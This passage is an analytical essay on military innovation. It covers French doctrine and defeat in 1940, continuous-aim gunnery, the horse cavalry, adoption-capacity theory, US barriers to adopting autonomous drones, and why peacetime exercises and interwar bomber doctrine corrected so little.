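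The Maginot Line did not use up the money for tanks. Ng puts its cost at about 5.3 billion francs, well under half of the 1936 arms programme. In 1938 the navy set aside 2.2 billion francs for a single base at Mers-el-Kébir in Algeria. The argument that the Line took money from tanks is stronger for the years before 1936, when fortification was the only part of the army's equipment budget with large, steady funding.

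The army's distrust of initiative also influenced the design of the Line. Its planners built a few large forts rather than many small blockhouses. According to Passmore, they feared that men in blockhouses would fight in small groups linked only by telephone, whereas in a large fort their officers could always see them.

The Line did not cover the Ardennes, a region of wooded hills on the Belgian and Luxembourg borders. The French relied on the difficult roads there, and on the river Meuse behind them, to slow an attacker, so they manned the sector thinly. Ng notes that three of the army's weakest reserve divisions stood exactly where the main German attack would come.

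### Tanks, radios and telephones

French tanks were at least as numerous as German ones, though historians' counts vary with what they include.

| Count | French tanks | German tanks | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughty | about 2,400 | 2,439 | Tanks available on the western front, without command vehicles |
| Ng, from the German historian Karl-Heinz Frieser | 4,100, with 3,254 facing the Germans | about 2,500 | The whole French stock as well as the tanks at the front |
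| Porch | 2,900 | not given | French forces in May 1940 |

Germany massed most of its ten armoured divisions for the main attack. By Doughty's count, France spread three armoured divisions, three mechanised divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies. Porch includes a fourth armoured division, which de Gaulle was still improvising when the fighting began, and finds that 960 of the 2,900 French tanks, about a third, were in armoured or mechanised divisions. The French had formed their armoured divisions only in 1940, so staffs and crews had barely practised together.

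Many French tanks were excellent on paper. The heavy Char B1 bis had thick armour and two guns, but it carried fuel for five hours at most, and its commander had to fire the turret gun and work the radio while commanding the tank.

Many other tanks had no radio, or one that could only receive. The army spent barely 0.15 per cent of its budget on radios, according to Porch. Some officers preferred runners, flags and pigeons, and many feared that the Germans would listen in. During the quiet first months of the war, the high command imposed radio silence to hide its units' positions, so the units could not practise with the sets they had. The army relied on telephones, which worked well enough while the front stayed still. In a moving battle, shells cut the lines, and units had to keep laying and recovering cable.

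An incident near Dunkirk on 31 May shows how long a simple request could take. Captain Paul Gail, who commanded a battery of anti-tank guns, saw German infantry crossing a canal in boats two kilometres away. His guns could not reach them, so he asked for fire from a heavier battery. The heavier battery opened fire the next day, after the French infantry had made its own request and the commander of the artillery group had agreed, but by then the Germans had moved on.

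### May 1940

Gamelin planned to meet the Germans in Belgium, and each version of his plan took the Allies further forward. In September 1939, he meant to advance to the river Escaut and keep much of the French Seventh Army in reserve near Reims. In November, he moved the line to the river Dyle, 65 to 95 kilometres further east, and gave the Seventh Army a place on it. In March 1940, he ordered that army to go on to Breda in the Netherlands and join the Dutch.

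General Alphonse Georges, the senior commander under Gamelin, complained that sending troops to the Netherlands took away his reserve when the Germans might attack the centre of the front. Gamelin replied that he could not abandon the Dutch. Shuster thinks Gamelin was preoccupied with matching German numbers, and he did so, with 151 Allied divisions facing 135 German ones when the attack came. But ten of the Allied divisions were Dutch and were soon overwhelmed, and some of the best French troops had gone to the far end of the line to join them.

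The Germans originally planned to attack through central Belgium, as Gamelin expected. Hitler found this plan too predictable and adopted General Erich von Manstein's idea instead. A secondary attack would draw the Allies into Belgium while most of the armoured divisions crossed the Ardennes and broke through at Sedan, between the advancing Allied armies and the Maginot Line.

The French fought well in the north. General René Prioux's cavalry corps, which included two of the mechanised divisions, went ahead to delay the Germans. Chemins de mémoire's *La bataille de la Dyle* describes how it took most of the impact from two German armoured divisions before falling back on the First Army, in position around Gembloux. The Germans attacked there on 14 and 15 May, and the French stopped them. Gunsburg argues that the battle exposed weaknesses in German methods that French doctrine was designed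 to exploit. The conditions favoured that doctrine, because the French knew where the enemy was coming from and had time to form a line and organise their artillery.

At Sedan the French had neither advantage. German aircraft bombed their positions for hours on 13 May. That afternoon, German infantry and engineers crossed the Meuse in small boats, with nearly all their tanks still on the other side, and the French reserve division facing them began to collapse. Early that evening its commander, General Pierre Lafontaine, received two infantry regiments and two battalions of light tanks for a counterattack. He waited for orders from his corps while messengers and fresh troops struggled along roads full of fleeing men. Only half of his force attacked, at about half past seven the next morning. German engineers had finished a bridge overnight, and German tanks broke up the attack.

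A stronger force, the 3rd Armoured Division, reached the area on 14 May. The French prepared to attack with it, then cancelled the attack and spread the tanks out to block the roads. This was roughly what they had been trained to do, since their doctrine called for sealing a gap before striking back. Ng adds that commanders later sent some of the division's heavy tanks to relieve La Ferté, a besieged fort at the end of the Maginot Line, although the main German force was about to break out ten miles to the north.

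The German armour then drove west and reached the Channel on 20 May, cutting off the armies in Belgium. The Seventh Army, which could have blocked the way from its old position near Reims, had started the battle about 240 kilometres north of Sedan. About 100,000 Allied soldiers died in the six-week campaign.

### Explaining the defeat

Doughty blames the defeat on doctrine and command. *The seeds of disaster*, The Cove's summary of his main book on the subject, says he faults overcentralised control and rigid tactics, and rejects the idea that the army lacked investment. The night that Lafontaine lost and Gail's wait for artillery both support his view. Gembloux fits his explanation less well, because the same doctrine worked there against the same enemy. Doctrine also doesn't explain why the Seventh Army went to Breda. *Were the French Really Doomed to Defeat in 1940?*, written by a French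 officer for The Strategy Bridge, argues that Gamelin broke his own doctrine when he committed his reserves. Doughty explains very well why the French could not recover from the surprise at Sedan, but their vulnerability to it came largely from Gamelin's plan.

Kier (1999) argues in *Imagining War* that politicians set the length of service, but the army's own culture determined its response. French officers assumed that only long-serving soldiers could attack, so when parliament gave them one-year conscripts, they chose a defensive doctrine. She denies that the lessons of 1914–1918 explain the choice.

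There is good evidence for the belief she describes. The corps commanders of 1925 doubted their reserve sergeants, and even de Gaulle assumed that armoured attack required professionals. The German army responded differently. Germany had brought back conscription only in 1935, and many of its reservists were poorly trained, but the army put its best men in the units that attacked and left weaker divisions to watch the Maginot Line.

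The dates are a problem for Kier's argument, because the manual that established methodical battle appeared in 1921, seven years before one-year service, and much of it came from Pétain's experience in 1917 and 1918. Short service may have made the army cling to the doctrine, and the more flexible manual of 1936 did follow the return to two-year service, but the doctrine itself came from the First World War. Kier's argument is stronger if she means that the army could have drawn different lessons from the war. Marshal Ferdinand Foch's followers had fought in it too, and they preferred manoeuvre.

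*Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* (Porch, 2000) was a direct reply to Kier. Porch argued that the British and French armies failed to carry out their doctrines, and that the doctrines themselves were not to blame. The winter of radio silence and the hastily formed armoured divisions support him, since no manual required either. But execution and doctrine are hard to separate in this campaign. Commanders who scattered the 3rd Armoured Division were following a doctrine of sealing gaps, and an army that expects slow, orderly battles has little reason to buy radios. In his 2022 book, Porch moved somewhat closer to Doughty's view, writing that the army struggled to modernise because it had no coherent doctrine, especially for tanks.

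Other historians put more weight on German risk-taking and French intelligence. Ernest May, whose *Strange Victory* Shuster discusses, found that French intelligence had collected many clues to an attack through the Ardennes, but nobody put them together. France had no equivalent of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee to compare reports from different ministries. The defeat was not inevitable, because it depended so much on Hitler's change of plan. Under the first plan, his armour would have run into the strongest Allied armies on ground they had chosen, and the fighting at Gembloux suggests that it might have stalled there.

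The intelligence failure doesn't excuse the missing reserve. Georges had no secret information when he warned that the Germans might attack in the centre. An army keeps reserves because its forecasts may be wrong, and at the start of the war Gamelin himself had told Georges to keep large reserves.

The decision to send the Seventh Army to Breda seems to have been the most damaging mistake, because it left the French unable to recover from any other. Slow command seems to have been the next most damaging. If the French had held the crossing at Sedan for even a few days, they could have brought up other troops. Culture and conscription help to explain why command was slow, but they affected the events of May less directly.

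### Which error France made

France's main error was to expect a slow German attack through central Belgium, and much of that expectation came from 1914–1918. Historians disagree about how far this amounts to copying the last war. In his 1974 article, Doughty wrote that the French had learned the lessons of the First World War "too well" and could imagine only a similar war. According to The Cove, however, Doughty denies in his later book that they tried to fight the Germans as they had in 1918. The later view is fairer, since the army had bought thousands of tanks and rewritten its manuals. But its commanders still expected to have about as much time to react as in 1918, and in that respect they did copy the last war.

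A less centralised army with the same equipment could have used that time better. Poor radios make delegation more useful, because an officer who cannot reach his superior has to decide for himself or do nothing. Lafontaine might have attacked on the evening of 13 May, while the Germans on his side of the river had almost no tanks. The 3rd Armoured Division might have attacked as a unit the next day instead of spreading out along the roads.

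French soldiers could learn to fight without waiting for orders. In December 1939, a Lieutenant Guilbert laid an ambush at an empty German post in the northern Vosges, and the Germans arrived from the wrong direction. The sergeant leading one of his groups fought them without waiting for instructions, captured an officer and withdrew in good order. But Guilbert led volunteers, and Passmore finds that such units met a good deal of opposition within the army. Whole divisions of reservists would have needed years of training to act on their own, and they never had it.

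Even then, delegation would not have brought back the Seventh Army or put more fuel in the heavy tanks, and German aircraft could have broken up an evening attack as well as a morning one. It could probably have gained several days at most. In that time, the armies in Belgium might have got back to France with their equipment, and the Germans would have had to fight them again on the Somme.

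## Careers, branches and the cost of adopting a new weapon

France bought thousands of modern tanks and then kept most of them in small units that supported the infantry. Buying a weapon is often the easiest part of adopting it. An armed force also has to decide who will command it, what people will stop practising in order to train with it, and which officers will earn promotion by using it. These decisions usually take command, training time or promotions away from someone else.

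A branch is a part of an armed force with its own careers and equipment, such as cavalry or naval aviation. A cavalry colonel of the 1930s had spent most of his working life learning to care for horses and lead mounted men. If tanks took over the cavalry's work, younger officers who understood engines would know more about the job than he did. He would have fewer mounted regiments to command, and money for horses would go to tank factories. Yet the army asked officers like him for advice about tanks, because they knew most about mobile warfare. Even an unselfish colonel could give bad advice because he thought highly of his own skills.

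### Continuous-aim firing

The best-known study of this problem, by the historian Morison (1950), concerns a better way of firing guns at sea. A ship rolls, so a gun fixed at one angle points above the target, then at it, then below it. Before 1898 the gunner estimated the range, usually about 2,800 yards, and turned a small wheel to raise the barrel to the right angle. He then left the wheel alone, looked along open sights and waited for the roll to bring them onto the target. He took a moment to press the firing button, so he had to decide to fire slightly early, and each gunner learned his own delay through long practice. Some guns had telescopic sights, but these moved with the barrel, and the recoil drove them into the gunner's eye.

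In 1898 Percy Scott, captain of the British warship *Scylla*, watched his crews shoot badly in rough weather and noticed one man doing better than the rest. Without realising it, the man was turning the wheel that raised and lowered his gun back and forth, which kept it partly on target as the ship rolled. To let every gunner do this, Scott changed the gears so that the wheel moved the barrel quickly, and mounted the telescope on a sleeve so that the barrel could recoil without it. He also rigged a small moving target at the muzzle and a light rifle in the breech so that gunners could practise every day. Within a year the *Scylla* had set remarkable records.

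All the parts already existed. Bradley Fiske, an American officer, had put a telescopic sight on a ship in 1892 and sketched the idea of continuous aim. His commanding officer judged the sight useless, and Fiske turned to another invention.

Accuracy improved enormously, though the gain is hard to measure exactly. In 1899 five American ships fired for five minutes each at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit its sails twice. Six years later, at the same range, one gunner hit a target 75 feet by 25 feet fifteen times in a minute, and half of those hits fell within a 50-inch square. Morison puts the gain at about 3,000 per cent, but admits that the figure does not mean much by itself. He compares one gunner with a whole squadron, so the figure probably exaggerates the average gain. But the old standard was certainly low. In the war with Spain in 1898, American ships fired about 9,500 shots,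 of which 121 hit.

William Sims, an American lieutenant, met Scott on the China Station and learned the method from him. According to the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, Sims's ship easily outshot the rest of the Asiatic Fleet at its next target practice. Over two years he sent 13 reports to Washington, in which he gave Scott's results and his own, described the equipment and training, and explained that American elevating gear was often too slow and American telescopes were useless.

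At first the navy's bureaus filed the reports and forgot them. Sims then wrote in deliberately shocking language and sent copies of his reports to other officers. Once the fleet was talking about his claims, the chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, had to answer. He wrote that American equipment was as good as British, so the fault must lie with the ships' officers, who trained the gunners. He added that continuous aim was impossible, because the bureau had found that five men working the elevating gear of a six-inch gun could not move it fast enough to make up for a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.

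But the bureau had run this experiment on dry land, at the Washington Navy Yard, where the men had to set a heavy barrel moving, stop it and swing it back. At sea, a barrel balanced on its mounting tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship rolls around it, as Newton's first law of motion implies. The gunner has much less work to do there, mainly overcoming friction and correcting small errors. Scott's ships and some American ones were already using the method when the bureau declared it impossible.

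After officials called Sims an egotist and a falsifier of evidence, he wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt. According to 1914-1918-online's *Sims, William Sowden*, Roosevelt overlooked the insubordination and gave him a chance to prove the system. He brought Sims home late in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice, a post Sims held for six years.

Some of Morison's explanations for the resistance are straightforward. Sims was a junior officer 8,000 miles away, he was criticising gear that the men in the bureaus had designed, and the navy had just won a war with its old methods. Morison thought it mattered more that a navy is a society built around its weapons, whose members sense that a new weapon will change their position in it. Barry Watts and Williamson Murray quote this remark at the head of their chapter *Military innovation in peacetime* (1996). Gunnery officers, whom nobody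 had taken very seriously, did become some of the most powerful men on board, and promotion lists soon reflected it. But Morison allows that the bureaus' officers may not have recognised their own fear of losing position, which makes this explanation hard to check. Their wish to defend their own designs is a simpler explanation, and accounts for the strange experiment just as well.

Morison also makes the bureaus look more inert than they were. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Gunnery and Turret Design* (1921) traces systematic gunnery training to an order that the Bureau of Navigation issued in September 1900, on the recommendation of the captain of a training ship, the *Amphitrite*. Sims did not join the battleship that took him to China until two months later. According to Blackley (2023), in *Laying the Groundwork for Sims*, the first Inspector of Target Practice was Albert Niblack, not Sims.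 Morison's general conclusion, that no armed service can reform itself, is therefore too strong. The navy had started to improve its gunnery training without Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had to overrule the Bureau of Ordnance on Scott's method. Sims's manner may have made this necessary. He told a friend he wanted "scalps", and Morison thinks Sims's opponents could no longer give in without looking weak or wrong.

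### The horse cavalry

The horse cavalry held out for decades, compared with about two years for the Bureau of Ordnance. In a 1958 study, the military historian Edward Katzenbach asked how the cavalry had survived so many weapons that seemed to make it obsolete. Automatic weapons, the petrol engine and the aircraft each forced cavalrymen to justify the horse again, and he found that they always managed to.

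When magazine rifles and machine guns arrived, British cavalrymen argued that horsemen could cross dangerous ground before the enemy did them much harm. In February 1900, General John French's division had done this, galloping through a Boer position on the way to Kimberley and losing few men. The British cavalry manual of 1907 insisted that the rifle could not replace the speed of the horse and "the terror of cold steel". In the mid-1920s Field Marshal Haig called tanks and aircraft accessories to the man and the horse. In 1938 Major General John Herr, the US Army's Chief of Cavalry, warned against replacing a proven animal with an unproven machine. Cavalrymen kept changing their reasons for keeping the horse, which suggests that many had decided to keep it before they had reasons.

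Some of the cavalry's reasons for resisting new weapons were good. Katzenbach himself, in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *From Horses to Tanks*, described American cavalry as "mounted infantry" who rode into action, dismounted and fought on foot. They carried pistols instead of sabres. A machine gun was much more dangerous to a mounted charge than to a rifleman who had left his horse behind a hill. American cavalrymen also called the tank "deaf and blind", and early tanks did have poor visibility and unreliable engines. The British attacked at Amiens on 8 August 1918 with more than 400 tanks, and only a handful were fit to fight four days later.

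Cavalrymen also argued that a country could not improvise mounted troops after war had begun, because men and horses needed training. The Union's cavalry had taken more than two years to become effective in the American Civil War. This was a sensible reason to keep some cavalry while the tank's future was in doubt.

Horses also stayed useful longer than their critics expected. In Palestine in September 1918, mounted troops rode around the Ottoman armies and cut off their retreat. The Soviet Union used cavalry in forests, marshes and snow throughout the Second World War, often together with tanks. The German army, now remembered for its tanks, used more than two million horses, mostly to pull guns and wagons. Horses did best where roads were bad, fuel was short or the enemy had too little firepower to stop them.

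The case for American horse units in that war is weaker. The Long Riders Guild Academic Foundation, which sympathises with Herr, argues that his quarrel with George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, kept some very capable mounted units out of the war. But while Soviet cavalry could ride to the front, American horses and their fodder would have had to cross an ocean in ships that the Allies needed for other things.

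Herr's worst mistake was to protect the horse at the expense of the cavalry's job. He resisted giving up mounted regiments to create mechanised ones, and in July 1940 the army put its tanks in a separate Armored Force, so cavalry officers lost control of mobile warfare. The war showed they were right that the cavalry's job still needed doing. The army intended its remaining mechanised cavalry mainly for scouting, but in combat these units had to take on the full range of work that horse cavalry had once done.

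### Money, organisation and who adopts first

People with no old skill to defend can find a new one easier to accept. Morison gives an example from industry. Ten American companies took up the Bessemer process for making steel between 1864 and 1871, and nine of them brought in experienced British workmen. The tenth, the Cambria Company, trained Pennsylvania farm boys. The nine did better at first. But the process kept improving, the British workmen resented every change to the method they knew, and by the end of the 1870s Cambria was well ahead.

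In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, built his adoption-capacity theory on this kind of difference. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) explains that, under this theory, the speed of adoption depends on both money and internal organisational change. The financial variable covers what each weapon costs and whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational variable covers how far a force must change its recruitment, training, doctrine and promotion. Horowitz expects change to be easier for a force that is young, spends money on experiments and defines its purpose broadly, as a navy does if it exists to win wars at sea rather than to operate battleships.

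The two variables give four combinations:

- **Low cost, little reorganisation.** The steel helmet is a small but clear example. France issued one in 1915, and Britain and Germany had their own by early 1916. Everyone adopts such things quickly, so nobody keeps an advantage for long.
- **High cost, little reorganisation.** Nuclear weapons took an enormous industrial effort, but in 1945 American airmen delivered them with bombers they already flew. The richest powers should adopt first and stay ahead.
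- **Low cost, much reorganisation.** Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group has to recruit, train and justify its attackers differently. Hezbollah took it up early in its existence, while older groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not make the same change. Here new organisations should adopt first, and money gives established ones little protection.
- **High cost, much reorganisation.** Carrier aviation needed expensive ships as well as promotion paths for airmen, and few navies have mastered it. Adoption should be slow and rare. States that cannot manage it will look for a strong ally or a cheaper way to counter the weapon.

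According to the theory, leading powers risk falling behind when a new method mainly requires reorganisation. Their past success is then a handicap, because they have more people in senior posts who are good at the old method. If the new method mainly requires money, they can usually spend enough to take the lead.

Organisational change is hard to measure in advance. Someone looking only at the new gears and telescope mounts needed for continuous-aim firing would have called it cheap and easy to adopt, yet it took a president to get it adopted. If scholars decide that an innovation was organisationally demanding only after seeing how slowly it spread, the theory explains nothing. To make predictions with it, they have to work out beforehand who would lose rank, money or status.

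### Autonomous drones and the US military

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, examines why the US military has trouble adopting AI in an August 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute. His main example is autonomous drones, which he defines as drones that can navigate, make decisions and carry out complex operations without human control. AI already helps American staffs process intelligence and choose targets, but drones still depend heavily on their pilots. Steckler lists eight overlapping barriers. The table sorts them by whether the main difficulty is money, organisation or the technology itself, and shows which ones are worth keeping.

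| Barrier | What it means for autonomous drones | Main difficulty | Worth keeping? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Small drones cannot carry the computers, sensors and batteries that reliable autonomy needs. | Technology | No |
| Cultural inertia | Officers fit drones into the ways of fighting they already know. | Organisation | No |
| Bureaucratic processes | Several offices and committees share control of one purchase. | Organisation | Minimum standards only |
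| Political obstacles | Congress protects old programmes and passes budgets late. | Organisation and money | Public control of spending and force |
| Industrial challenges | American labour and parts are expensive, and China dominates supplies of batteries and rare earths. | Money | No |
| Testing and evaluation | Officials must show that a drone works in combat conditions and does not endanger its own side. | Technology and organisation | Yes |
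| Integration complexities | Units need trained operators, doctrine, spare parts, and control of airspace and radio frequencies. | Organisation | No |
| Oversight constraints | Commanders must approve missions and the use of force. | Organisation | Yes |

Steckler's best evidence of cultural inertia comes from his own branch. In 2006 an aviation brigade in Iraq experimented with helicopters and drones working together, and its commander said success rates rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95. In 2014 the army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with an older drone, the Shadow, chiefly to give the pilots an extra pair of eyes. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could handle. Some units left theirs behind when they went to war. Even so, in 2021 the army named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the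 pairing. The army continued the programme until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

The army made two seemingly opposite mistakes with the drone. It treated the drone as a helicopter accessory, much as Haig had treated the tank as an accessory to the horse, and then it would not drop the programme when it failed. Both mistakes served careers, because pilots kept their central place and officers who reported success did better than those who complained. The Washington think tank CNAS (2020) noted that people in the Defense Department might likewise see AI as a threat to their role and identity.

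Procurement adds delay even when everyone wants the new weapon. After each cost overrun or failed programme, officials added rules to prevent another, and staff learned to put compliance first. In 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly Switchblade drones. These cost about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost under $1,000. Replicator's leaders had hoped to avoid new bureaucracy by using the armed services' money instead of a separate budget. But the services insisted on using their existing contracts, and a committee of their officers helped choose the aircraft. Two offices managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and one for its munition.

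The Pentagon has since abolished its slow process for approving requirements and put one executive in charge of each group of programmes. This should help, but the F-35 fighter has had one central office since 2001 and still had over a decade of delays and $250 billion in cost growth. Faster rules can also leave gaps. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, traced an imaginary AI programme through the Pentagon's 2020 procedure for buying software. The procedure handled frequent updates and general cybersecurity well, but gave weak or no guidance on controlling training data or on when to retrain a model whose performance had slipped. Some of that advice existed in supplementary documents, which each programme office had to find and interpret. The test was done on paper, so it identifies missing instructions but doesn't measure how much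 time real programmes lose.

American procurement can be quick. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a small company, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone reverse-engineered from an Iranian one. The drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

Horowitz's theory fits much of this. The Air Force's planned unmanned wingmen are expensive, but it will fly them in small numbers beside its existing fighters, and Steckler thinks they will soon have the computers and sensors they need. Cheap drones in great numbers require new training, tactics and supply chains, and the US military, the richest in the world, has been slow to adopt them. Ukraine has far less money and uses about 9,000 drones a day. But Ukraine is fighting for survival, which may explain as much of the difference as flexibility does, and some of its own leaders at first dismissed small pilot-guided drones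 as too primitive. Price also matters more than it should if these drones are simply "cheap", as the theory labels them. One manufacturer told reporters that American-made drones without Chinese parts cost a hundred times as much.

*Honchoing AI in the Air Force*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says the real test is integration rather than invention. The table supports this up to a point, because more of the barriers are organisational than technical or financial. But Steckler does not measure how much delay each barrier causes, so counting them cannot show which matters most. A single technical limit could hold back full autonomy even if the Pentagon reorganised perfectly. Steckler reports that the best object-recognition models small enough to run on a drone perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions.

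A major war would remove some barriers faster than others. Steckler expects political quarrels and paperwork to disappear first, and military culture to change once the old methods had visibly failed. Shortages of factories, batteries and trained people would last longer. Ukraine received its first F-16 fighters, a thoroughly proven aircraft, in August 2024, 15 months after the United States agreed to let it have them.

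Some delay is worth accepting. Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and human oversight rather than abandon them, and to set minimum standards for what it buys. He recalls that the army rushed the M-16 rifle into service in Vietnam, where it often failed marines in combat, and issued untested body armour in the early 2000s. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that forces which adopt AI too eagerly could escalate a conflict by accident, because their systems do not understand context. The amount of testing should depend on the weapon. Ukraine has cut approval for some drones to two weeks, and its soldiers stop using a cheap model if it fails, but it would be reckless to approve an aircraft that selects its own targets in the same way. Yet in May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 per cent to the staff of its testing office and 80 per cent to the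 office's budget.

Human approval also takes time. Pilots told Steckler that they waited about five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. Someone has to be responsible for deciding whom to kill, though an hour may be too long to wait.

A cautious officer and an obstructive one can look alike. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis of Yemen put off installing an AI-based software update because he was unsure of using it in combat. Steckler blames the lack of doctrine and training, and he is probably right, but the captain was also right to wait. A ship under missile attack is a bad place to learn new software, and he could install it later. The Bureau of Ordnance had no such excuse in 1902, since it was not in combat and could have sent someone to watch Sims's gunners at target practice.

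## Why peacetime testing corrects so little

A peacetime army can test its weapons and ideas in exercises, war games and firing trials. If these worked well, it could discover that its doctrine was wrong without losing a battle. Michael Howard gave a reason to doubt them in a 1961 lecture to officers. As Murray retells it, Howard compared a peacetime army to a surgeon who stops operating on people for twenty or thirty years, reads books and practises on rubber dummies, and then goes back to work. Nobody would be surprised if his patients did badly. Officers can read history to make up for some of this lost practice. But according to *Michael Howard and the Historian’s Craft* (Kitchen and Mitchell, 2022), Howard warned the same audience that historians make battles look far more orderly than they were.

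Preparing for war in peacetime is like practising surgery on a dummy, except that armed forces will also face an enemy who tries to defeat them. A surgeon can't learn from a dummy how a patient will bleed, but he can find out that his scalpel is blunt. Armed forces can likewise check in peacetime whether a crew can find a town in the dark or whether a warhead explodes. Some of the most damaging surprises of the Second World War were simple faults like these, which somebody could have found years earlier.

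### What exercises leave out

Soldiers on an exercise know that nobody will kill them. An umpire can declare a battalion destroyed, but the men in the next battalion haven't watched their friends die, so they carry on as before. The French reserve division at Sedan began to collapse after hours of bombing, and no manoeuvre could have shown how its men would react.

The umpires also have to decide who would have won a real fight, and the rules they use usually come from accepted doctrine. If doctrine keeps tanks beside the infantry, the rules may let tanks advance only at walking pace. The army will then not find out what fast tanks can do on their own, however many times it repeats the exercise. Enthusiasts for a new weapon can also write their assumptions into the rules. If airmen assume that fighters will rarely find bombers, the bombers will do well in the exercise even if they would do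 badly in war.

When an exercise goes badly, the people running it also have good reasons to blame bad luck, start again or change the rules. Failing in front of senior officers is embarrassing, and a commander who loses may expect the loss to affect his next posting. A large exercise takes months or years to plan, and its sponsor often hopes to win money or approval for the idea under test.

### How much one result should change a mind

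Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much these weaknesses matter. In its simplest form, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by a factor, which is the chance of seeing the result if the belief is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the belief is false.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer thinks the odds are 4 to 1 against a new weapon being better than the old one, so the odds in its favour are 0.25. An exercise then favours the new weapon. Because exercises are so artificial, he thinks this would happen 60 per cent of the time if the weapon were better and 50 per cent of the time if it were not. He therefore multiplies his odds by 60/50, or 1.2, which raises them to 0.3. A poor weapon would be much less likely to do well in combat, so a good result there would lead him to multiply the original odds by 5, raising them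 to 1.25.

| Evidence in favour of the weapon | Calculation | Odds in its favour | Probability that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| One exercise | 0.25 × 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Seven exercises | 0.25 × 1.2⁷ | 0.90 | 47% |
| Eight exercises | 0.25 × 1.2⁸ | 1.07 | 52% |
| One combat result | 0.25 × 5 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Any number of exercises whose rules presuppose the old doctrine | 0.25 × 1 × 1 × ... | 0.25 | 20% |

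The officer needs eight favourable exercises in a row before he should think the weapon is probably better, whereas one favourable result in combat is enough. If the exercise rules are based on the old doctrine, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the weapon is better. Each exercise then multiplies his odds by 1, so no number of them should change his mind.

Eight exercises is an optimistic estimate, because even a better weapon would lose 40 per cent of them. Each loss multiplies the odds by 0.8 (40 divided by 50), which slightly more than cancels a win. At that rate, the officer would need about 70 exercises to reach even odds. The calculation also treats each exercise as separate evidence, but exercises run under the same rules share the same faults.

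An officer who stays sceptical after a new technology does well in several exercises may therefore be reasoning correctly from poor evidence. Replacing him with someone more open-minded would not improve the evidence. An enthusiast who treats two or three such successes as proof is claiming too much.

### The bomber

Between the wars, many airmen believed that bombers could win a war almost by themselves. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force from 1919 to 1930, expected bombing to cripple an enemy's industry and cause social upheaval. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation*, he opposed buying fighters both before and after he retired. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament that the bomber would always get through.

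Airmen at the US Army's Air Corps Tactical School had a more exact version, in which bombers would fly high in daylight and destroy the few targets on which the rest of the enemy's economy depended. Murray writes that these officers expected no serious air defence and thought the enemy could not adapt. They had no particular enemy in mind, so they looked for weak points in the economy they knew best, the American one. Germany's economy turned out to have quite different strengths and weaknesses.

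Murray thinks the airmen could not have proved most of this before a war. He is right about the effect of bombing on a society, since no exercise could show whether the people of a bombed city would give up. But the theory also assumed that crews could find their targets, and an air force can test that in peacetime.

In August 1941, a report by David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant who worked for Churchill's scientific adviser, showed the RAF how inaccurate its night bombing was. Until then, the RAF had relied mainly on what its crews reported. Bensusan-Butt examined more than 600 photographs that bombers had taken during night attacks in June and July. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets, only a third had come within five miles, and over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, only one in ten had. About a third of the aircraft sent out had not claimed to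 reach the target, so the figure for the whole force was closer to one in five. Even five miles was a loose standard, because a circle with that radius covers nearly 80 square miles, much of it open country.

The RAF could have used cameras to run much the same test over the British countryside in the 1930s, without an enemy. After the report, the RAF brought in radio navigation and trained specialist crews to mark targets for the other crews. It also moved to attacking whole cities, which were easier to find than factories.

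The Americans could see their targets better in daylight, but German fighters could also see the American bombers. By 1943 the bombers were flying deep into Germany, beyond the range of their escorts. On 17 August, 376 of them set out for an aircraft factory at Regensburg and ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt, and 60 did not return. On 14 October, 291 went to Schweinfurt again, and the Germans shot down another 60, more than one in five. At that rate, almost no crew would have completed the 25 missions required for a tour.

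The remedy was the long-range escort fighter. American fighters already carried extra fuel tanks that the pilot could drop, and from December 1943 the P-51 Mustang, fitted with such tanks, could escort the bombers much further into Germany. The Eighth Air Force, which flew these raids from England, largely stopped making deep attacks without escorts after October 1943 and resumed deep attacks in strength, with escorts, early in 1944. Within a few months the German fighter force was losing experienced pilots faster than it could replace them.

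Combat gave much stronger evidence than any exercise, yet the method changed only after two disasters. The Americans could blame the August losses on fog, which had delayed the Schweinfurt force and given German fighters time to land, refuel and attack a second time. They had also seen the British give up most daylight bombing after heavy losses in December 1939, but thought that their own better-armed bombers, flying in tight formation, would do better. Murray judges that their doctrine had become dogma, so airmen had to learn the same lessons several times, and many died as a result.

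Murray credits the bombing doctrine with a significant part in destroying the German war economy, once commanders had adapted it to the conditions they met. The airmen were right that industry was vulnerable to bombing, but they badly misjudged what it would take to reach it. Peacetime exercises could at least have raised doubts about that judgment, because the British showed before the war that radar and ground controllers could guide fighters to incoming bombers.

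### The torpedo

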